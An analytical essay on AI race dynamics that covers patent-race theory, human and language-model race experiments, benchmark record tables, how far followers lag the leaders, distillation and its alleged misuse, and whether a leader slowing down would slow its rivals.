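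*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models firms competing for a single patent. Followers can sometimes jump ahead, but not in the first case the paper considers, where the firm with more experience always stays ahead as long as it keeps working. In that case, if the race would be unprofitable with both firms in it throughout, even a tiny head start decides the race. The follower foresees that it will eventually have to quit, so it quits at once.

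Leapfrogging becomes possible if research has separate stages or if firms learn of each other's progress after a delay. With separate stages, a follower may by luck finish the first stage before the leader, and the leader may then quit. In one version of the model, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. A firm two or more steps behind drops out. A firm one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, at least when the finish isn't too far away. When firms are level near the finish, both take two steps.

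AI development seems to meet both conditions. The first reasoning models look like the completion of a new stage, and developers can't see each other's internal models. The prediction that followers drop out fits much less well, because a patent race has a single prize, whereas the second-best AI company can still sell its models. The prediction that rivals compete hardest when they are close together probably carries over. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly equal. If so, a leader that slows down may cause its rival to put in more effort at first, even if the rival would eventually have been willing to pace.

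### People playing the race

People may not reason like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. They paired participants as rival technology companies, and in each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

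Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

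These treatments change the incentives a great deal. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who always chooses Unsafe can expect about 109 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 49 at 60% and 12 at 90%. Always playing Safe would earn 59. Yet participants chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypothesis. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either.

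Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment later. It differed from the other two treatments by about a third of a standard deviation. Their regressions and discussion suggest more Unsafe choices when the risk was low, although one caption in the paper has the opposite result.

With their main hypotheses unsupported, the researchers looked for other explanations of people's choices. The strongest predictor was the opponent's previous choice. In their fullest models, when a player had just played Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 65% chance. This is mildly encouraging for a developer that hopes others will copy its restraint. However, the factor was only about 1.3 (p = 0.057) in another analysis that allowed each pair its own general tendency, so some of the apparent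 influence may come from differences between pairs.

The finding in the paper's title is that players who lag choose Unsafe more often. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would take a 50% chance to 57%. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.048 in a model that accounted for players' first choices and 0.113 in one that didn't. The pattern also didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Among them, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. This may be partly because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit.

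The rules also encourage players who are behind to choose Unsafe, because only a winner can suffer a setback. A player who is certain to lose earns more by choosing Unsafe and faces no risk. A real developer that is behind can still cause a serious accident, so the experiment probably understates such a developer's reasons for caution.

If the finding does carry over to AI companies, B should feel less pressure to cut corners when A slows down, because B is no longer behind. This is a more hopeful prediction than the patent model's. But A would then be the one falling behind, which would make it harder for A to stick to its slower pace. The experiment doesn't show whether small releases calm a rival, because participants couldn't save up progress and release it all at once.

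### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same two-player game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Each model played against itself at all three levels of maximum risk, producing 60 sequences of choices per model. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

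The models also responded to different things. In a statistical model that predicted each player's next choice, the opponent's last action accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. It accounted for only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players was the strongest predictor. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but unlike people's choices, its choices had no single strong predictor.

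Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, which resembles the human finding about laggards. When the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time under ordinary instructions, almost regardless of its position. Adding more players didn't steadily raise or lower the rate for either model.

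The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but their choices were very sensitive to instructions. In the five that Pham and colleagues tested for this, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe.

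## Benchmark records of who leads and how closely others follow

In some of the patent-race models, a follower can jump past the leader. AI developers have overtaken each other several times since 2024, but nearly always by a small margin.

The September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index gives scores for models released between early 2023 and August 2026. The table lists every model released since the start of 2024 that scored higher than all earlier ones. The scores and 90% intervals are Epoch's, and the gains are calculated from its unrounded scores. The first gain is over GPT-4, released in March 2023.

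| Date | Model | Developer | Score | 90% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
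| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
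| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

The median industry step is 2.0 points. The two largest, from OpenAI's first reasoning models, make up about a third of the 36-point rise. They are also the only steps where the new model's interval doesn't overlap the previous record holder's. Even allowing for the errors that recent models share, a model that sets a record by less than a point, as Claude Fable 5 did, is only slightly more likely than not to be better than the previous record holder.

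Refitting the index can also change the list. In Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.6 points, half the gain shown in the table. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in the same edition, which would have made it the record holder for two weeks in February and March. By September, refitting had lowered its score to 154.6, and it no longer counted as a past record holder.

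Which model leads can depend on the index used. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company with its own composite index, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, while Epoch had Astra two points ahead.

Developers have set more records since the last entry in the table. In Epoch's newsletters, the frontier rose from 169 in October to 174 in November, with Claude Fable 5.2. If the two editions are comparable and no other model came in between, that was a step of about 5 points, the largest since o1.

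GPT-4 was probably a larger step than any in the table. Epoch's data start in 2023, so they don't include the model that GPT-4 overtook. But the versions of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, that Epoch scored came out after GPT-4 and reached only 113 to 118, compared with GPT-4's 126, which suggests a step of at least 8 points. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 then led for roughly a year, and no model since has led for even a third as long. This step therefore came from a developer with no close rival, at a time when the frontier otherwise moved slowly. Epoch's trend for models without reasoning is only 6 points a year.

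### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch counted 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Despite these frequent changes, OpenAI had the best released model for about 80% of the period covered by the table. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. In the other nine, the lead moved to a different developer, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

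The time until a *different* developer matches a record is more useful for this topic. By the end of August 2026, other developers had matched 16 of the 17 records, all except Claude Fable 5's. The median wait was three months. The shortest was 16 days, when OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest was seven months, from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, but xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.2 points of o3, effectively a tie, after 12 weeks.

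When the lead moved to another developer, the median industry step was again 2.0 points. The only such step above 3 points was o1-mini's, which a new training method made possible. OpenAI, which found the method, was only one point behind Anthropic when it released the model. No developer in this record has come from far behind and passed the leader by a wide margin.

However, individual developers have made very large jumps over their own previous best models. In March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Google's best score by 8.4 points, from 136.2, while raising the industry's best score by 2.0 points.

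Meta is the most extreme case. Its best model in April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0, and Muse Spark, released a year later, scored 152.6. Meta's own step was almost 20 points, which could have been a large step for the public if other developers had released nothing. The industry step was zero because GPT-5.4 Pro was already 6 points higher than Muse Spark. Even without OpenAI's releases, models from both Anthropic and Google would have kept Muse Spark from setting a record.

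### How far behind the followers are

There are two common measures of how far a follower is behind. One is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's level. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. The other is the gap in points on a given day. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5.2 points below Claude Fable 5.

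Most published estimates of how far models trail the leader are for open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them were on average 3 months and about 7 points behind the most capable models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated this to 4 months and 8 points for the period since January 2026.

These two numbers don't show that open-weight developers are falling behind, because the one-month difference between the estimates is small next to Epoch's revisions to its scores. Epoch compared the 7-point gap of October 2025 to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 3 points apart in the September 2026 edition. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the first edition and 140.6 in the later one, a revision nearly as large as the biggest industry step since 2024. Part of the change may be because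 Epoch scored different settings of the same model separately in 2025.

The 4-month lag and the 8-point gap also don't match, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at the recent trend. This may be because the lag counts only how long a new open-weight model took to match an older closed one, while the average gap also includes the weeks before that release, when the best closed models had improved and open-weight developers had released nothing new. An open-weight developer is furthest behind just before its next release, so a large step by that developer is least likely to be a large step for the industry at that point.

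Other estimates of the lag are mostly longer:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at 4 to 7 months.
- An estimate from October 2026 put it at 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks.
- A comparison of public and private benchmarks found 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

Followers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks more than leaders do, which would explain the difference between public and private tests. If the private tests are more accurate, followers are about 9 to 12 points behind at the recent trend, rather than 5 to 7. However, outsiders can't check the questions on private tests and may not know how well they represent useful work.

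The gap also depends on which skills are measured, since a follower can be close on average but far behind in the skill that worries people most. This may be why the estimated lag in cyber skills is longer than Epoch's general estimate, although narrow estimates also tend to be noisier. Epoch AI needs only two benchmarks to score a model in a single field, compared with four for an overall score.

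These estimates also depend on which of the leader's models count. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations were already using it to find and fix bugs before the public release. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. A restricted model was therefore probably already having large effects on computer security, but it has no score in Epoch's September table. Followers' lags are longer than the published estimates if they are measured from when a model like this exists rather than from when the public can use it.

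The public lag is still the right one to use for studying industry steps. The internal frontier matters more for whether a follower could overtake a leader that stopped training, because a leader with a stock of stronger unreleased models could keep releasing record-setting models throughout a pause of several months.

### Do developers improve most where they are behind?

If followers respond to the leader, a stronger leader might spur them to improve. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested a similar idea with data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. LM Arena uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

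Their data run from March 2024 to September 2026 and include 422 models from 59 organisations. They focused on eight categories that the site had rated throughout, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each category, they looked at what happened when a developer's top model changed:

improvement = β × (gap to the best rival before the release) + adjustments

Some developers are always better at some categories, and in some quarters everyone improves in a category. The adjustments remove both effects, which could otherwise mislead, to show whether a developer gains more than usual in a category when it has fallen further behind than usual there.

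The estimate of β is 0.48, so a gap that is 10 points larger goes with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimate is based on 106 changes of top model by 12 developers, and β is positive for 10 of the 12. When Raman and colleagues compared only categories within the same release, β rose to 0.95, so the result is unlikely to come from a few releases that were unusually good at everything.

If a model's old rating is too low by chance, its gap and its later improvement both look too large, which produces a positive β even if nobody is catching up. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the result barely changed. They also split about 116,000 votes at random into two halves to measure how much catch-up would appear from noise alone. It was about 0.10, well below 0.48.

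But a large gap can come from a weak developer or from a strong rival. To separate the two, they predicted the new model's rating from the developer's old rating and the best rival's rating:

new rating = ρ × (old rating) + δ × (best rival's rating) + adjustments

If a strong rival spurs a developer on, δ should be positive. The estimate was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12, so 10 extra points for the best rival could be associated with anything from about 3 points less to 1.5 points more for the developer's next model. Raman and colleagues concluded that developers improve mostly where they themselves are weak, and found no evidence that a stronger rival frontier predicts a stronger next model.

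This fits the simplest assumption in the arithmetic of industry steps, that B releases the same models whatever A does, but the support is weak. The second regression adjusts for each calendar quarter, which removes anything that raises all ratings in that quarter. It can detect a developer chasing a rival's lead in a single category, such as mathematics. But if OpenAI's release of o1 made every other developer faster in every category, the adjustment would remove most of that effect.

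Raman and colleagues also found that the top of the leaderboard has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th shrank by 66%. Because one company can hold several of those ranks, they also counted developers and found 2.4 times as many within 100 points of the leader. Usage has also become less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers (a measure that gives more weight to those with a larger share of usage) grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

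Models may be crowded together on the leaderboard partly because people choosing between two answers no longer notice the difference between a good model and a better one, particularly on everyday requests. That could explain why the leaderboard shows strong convergence while the gap Epoch measures between open and closed models hasn't clearly narrowed.

Another possible explanation, from a mathematical model in the same paper, is that each extra unit of investment produces less improvement for developers at the front than for those further back. If that holds and developers keep improving in proportion to their gaps, the gaps eventually shrink to nothing. This can fail, as it did when the first reasoning models introduced a new way to improve and the leader gained more than anyone else for a while.

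### What this means if one developer holds back

Deleting one developer's models is a crude test of how much the benchmark record depends on that developer. The largest industry step since February 2024 was 6.6 points. Without OpenAI, which set 12 of the 17 records, the largest would have been 6.1, by Gemini 3 Pro. Without Anthropic, it would have been 7.6, because o1-mini would have followed a weaker model. Without Google, it would still have been 6.6.

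Deleting OpenAI is much more drastic than any plausible form of restraint, yet it hardly changes the size of the largest step. It does lower the frontier, by as much as 7.5 points in the winter of 2024–25, so some capabilities would have arrived months later. But the other developers were close enough to take the next steps, and their scores were too close together for those steps to be enormous. On this evidence, a leader that holds back should expect another developer to pass it within a few months, usually by a small margin.

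However, past steps are a poor guide to rare events. None of the 17 steps was larger than 7 points, but even if the odds never changed and every record were independent, the chance that any given record exceeds 7 points could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. With seven or eight records a year, a 16% chance would mean about one such step a year. GPT-4, which falls just outside the period, was probably one.

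The deletion test also assumes that everyone else would have released the same models on the same dates. One of the models that fills the gap left by OpenAI is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released four months after o1-mini. If DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that reasoning models worked, R1 should arrive later or be weaker in a world without OpenAI. A company with a finished model may also bring its launch forward or hold it back because of what a competitor does. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026.

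There are at least two possible reasons why the developers are so close together, and both would produce much the same table of records and the same short lags. The developers may buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, in which case the others will keep going at full speed and pass a leader that slows down. Or the followers may be copying the leader, in which case they will slow down too once there is less to copy.

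## How far distillation and copying tie followers to the leader

Distillation is the most direct way followers could stay close to the leader by copying it. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from a stronger model (the teacher).

### How training on another model's outputs works

The developer usually starts with a student model that has already learned language and general knowledge from ordinary text. The developer writes a large set of questions that require the skill it wants to teach, sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It checks the answers, for instance by checking the final number or running the code, and discards the bad ones. Then it trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

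At each point in a saved answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher chose. If p is the teacher's probability for a token x and q is the student's, training reduces

average loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The loss is smallest when q equals p everywhere, which means that the student behaves exactly like the teacher. Nothing in the formula rewards a better answer than the teacher's. In the original form of distillation, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. A rival that sees only finished answers gets less information from each one, but the target is the same.

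Filtering the teacher's solutions lets a student do somewhat better than the teacher's average. Suppose the teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. A developer that asks eight times and keeps only correct solutions has a 94% chance of getting at least one, and a student trained on such solutions may end up more reliable than the teacher. The extra skill comes from the developer's ability to recognise a right answer. If the teacher never solves a problem, the student has no correct solution to copy.

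Distillation can use small amounts of data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The project appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

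In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own trial and error instead of imitating the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), developers also use a stronger model to write tasks for this kind of training and to grade the student's attempts. The teacher's capability limits the student less here, because setting a problem or judging an answer is often easier than finding the answer.

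### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Distillation matters most to developers that can't afford to train at the leaders' scale. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considered three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, or using the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch argued that only invention gives such a developer a chance of overtaking the frontier, because the other two mainly help it catch up. Any of the three closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the leaders, so a method that doubles everyone's training efficiency would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

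Epoch thought that richer companies probably have the advantage in inventing new methods, though a shortage of compute also gives a developer reasons to be inventive. A developer with little compute badly needs methods that save it, and a failed gamble costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. But testing new ideas takes so much compute that AI companies spend more on experiments than on anything else. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute the larger the model. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. And OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

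Knowing that a method works helps others replicate it. After Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of the design. By Epoch's reading of a published chart, the academic version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If that's true, a leader's closest rivals barely need its outputs to copy a method, because knowing that the method works is enough.

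Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need to train a model with it, which Epoch estimated would take about three months. The leaders keep improving in the meantime, and they can also copy good ideas from poorer developers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch noted that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to do research.

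The best evidence against Epoch's scepticism comes from reasoning models. Epoch estimated that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though the o1 figure is speculative, and R1 came within a few points of o1 on the capability index. Epoch named breakthroughs of this kind as the main exception to its argument. The exception matters here because OpenAI's first reasoning models produced the two largest industry steps since 2024. Followers may need the least compute to copy the leader just after a large step, when the new method is still far from fully exploited.

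### Measurements of distillation

DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models. The table shows how close they came to R1's performance, using scores compiled by Epoch AI. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

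| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student scored below its teacher, R1, on every test. The largest came fairly close, with 87% to 97% of R1's scores. The smallest reached only 36% of R1's score on AIME, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25% it could get by guessing among four options, but it reached 86% of R1's score on MATH, so a comparison using only MATH would make it seem to have nearly caught up.

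The estimated compute savings vary just as much with the test. Distillation from R1 took several times less pretraining compute than ordinary training to reach a given GPQA score. On MATH, Epoch put the saving at multiple orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold or more. Epoch was suspicious of such a large difference and looked for evidence from a wider range of skills.

Epoch found two rough indications of how much distillation helps. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treated sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56%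 of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests, particularly ones that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch guessed, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but not tenfold. If the true saving were fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold, which would help the follower a lot but not enough to catch up. Of the two indications, one measures a saving in training data and the other a saving in model size, and neither converts neatly into compute.

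A follower that uses distillation also still needs to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well in many different settings usually takes large-scale trial and error, which a follower has to run itself. The student model has to be reasonably large too. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could have the same broad abilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, concedes that a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

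### Anthropic's disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude against its terms of service. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the developers mainly targeted coding, software tool use and the reasoning needed for long tasks.

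If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggested it might, MiniMax could have collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into the Qwen models. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would come to only about 1.5 billion tokens. Some asked Claude to grade answers or write out step-by-step reasoning, which may be more useful per token. Even so, the disclosure is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek than about MiniMax.

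Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is accurate, collecting outputs from a new leader takes a follower almost no time. Most of a follower's lag must then come from later work, such as selecting data, training and testing.

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it covered the accusations. In July 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the US accusations lacked evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's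 Question*, 2026). Independent researchers also saw little evidence for the claim about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

The ministry's statement also pointed to how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, which is a reasonable objection to the strongest version of the accusation. Kimi K3 came out no more than about six weeks after Fable 5, which leaves little time to train a model from scratch on Fable's outputs. The short gap doesn't rule out using those outputs in the last stages of training, or using outputs from earlier Claude models throughout.

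Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reported that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

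Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. It has since attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP, an American think tank sympathetic to Anthropic's concerns, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that all these counts are unverified allegations by the provider. Even if the counts are all correct, they measure only how much the followers collected, not how much their models improved.

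### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the United States could usefully slow its own AI companies before reaching any agreement with China. One of their reasons was that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

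People often argue that the US can't slow down alone because China would overtake it, and sometimes the same people argue that China keeps up by copying public American models. The newsletter post *America First* points out that if China's progress depends on America's, the worry about being overtaken is much weaker.

How closely followers are tied to the leader depends on what they can do without it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question is what the gap would look like if the US slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the US. The US-derived part includes distillation, espionage and the use of American models to speed up research, all of which would yield less if American models stopped improving. It also includes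 smuggled chips, which would keep working at the same speed.

A simple illustrative model makes the crux clearer. Suppose a follower gains h points a year on the Epoch index from its own work, plus an amount that grows with its distance from the best released model:

follower's speed = h + k × gap

The value of k sets how strongly the leader speeds up the follower. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year and the follower stays 8 points behind, so it also gains 14 points a year. The follower could be copying a lot (h = 4, k = 1.25) or making most of its progress independently (h = 10, k = 0.5). Both explanations fit the past perfectly, but they make different predictions if every leading developer slows to 7 points a year.

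| | Follower mostly copies (h = 4) | Follower mostly does its own work (h = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's gain in the first year | 11.0 points | 12.5 points |
| What happens to the gap | Settles at 2.4 points | Closes after about 20 months, and the follower takes the lead |
| Eventual speed of the frontier | 7 points a year | 10 points a year |

In the long run, the frontier moves at the leaders' speed or at h, whichever is higher. So a slowdown to 7 points a year achieves its full aim if the follower depends heavily on copying, and more than half of it if the follower doesn't. A complete stop is harder to sustain, because any follower with some progress of its own eventually passes a leader that stands still. In this example, that would take about 12 months for the copier and 8 months for the more independent follower.

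After a year of slowdown, the two kinds of follower differ by only 1.5 points, which is within the error of the index, so policymakers might not find out which kind a follower is until it is close to overtaking the leader.

### What nobody knows about the follower's share

The value of h for real developers is almost entirely a matter of opinion. A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed. They said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official gave a number.

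SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores don't separate a follower's own progress from its gains through distillation, the same problem as with h and k above. Researchers also look for words and phrases that particular models overuse, and infer from shared phrasing which models learned from which. One such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. Even when shared phrasing shows that one model learned from another, it doesn't show how much it learned.

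In its policy paper, Anthropic put the US lead at several months or more and thought that acting against both distillation and evasion of chip controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. That implies that followers depend heavily on the US, but the forecast doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of evading chip controls, and Anthropic has a stake in the policy.

An experiment would be more informative. A developer could train two copies of the same model, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare them on private tests across many skills. The R1 students come closest to this, but they are smaller than followers' flagship models, and their published scores cover only a few subjects. *America First* called for a measure of how much of any non-US release comes from the public capabilities of US models, but none seems to exist yet.

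### When only one developer slows down

Lifland and colleagues' argument concerns the whole American industry, and it is much weaker for a single company because followers can switch to distilling another company's models. The Chinese projects that Reuters reviewed used OpenAI's models, Anthropic's disclosure concerned Claude, and DeepSeek may have moved on to Gemini. If Anthropic alone held back, a follower could distil the best model from OpenAI or Google, and would lose only the benefit of Claude's lead in particular skills such as coding.

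A's closest rivals probably depend on its outputs even less. OpenAI and Google have as much compute as anyone and have made major discoveries of their own, so for them h is likely to be near their full speed. They are also the developers most likely to pass A first. It therefore seems reasonable to hope that a group of leaders slowing down together would slow everyone, but not that one of several leaders slowing down alone would.

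A leader could also cut off its followers by withholding its models. *America First* suggested that US companies might keep their lead by releasing capabilities more slowly while continuing to improve internally. This would hinder distillation, which requires access to the teacher model, but it would also make a later industry step larger.

### What frequent releases give a follower

Small steps have the opposite problem, because each release gives followers a new teacher model. If a leader gains 14 points a year and releases its best model every six months, its public model is on average 3.5 points behind its internal one. With monthly releases, the average gap is 0.6 points. Followers therefore get a teacher about 3 points stronger on average, and MiniMax's switch suggests that they would start using each new one almost immediately.

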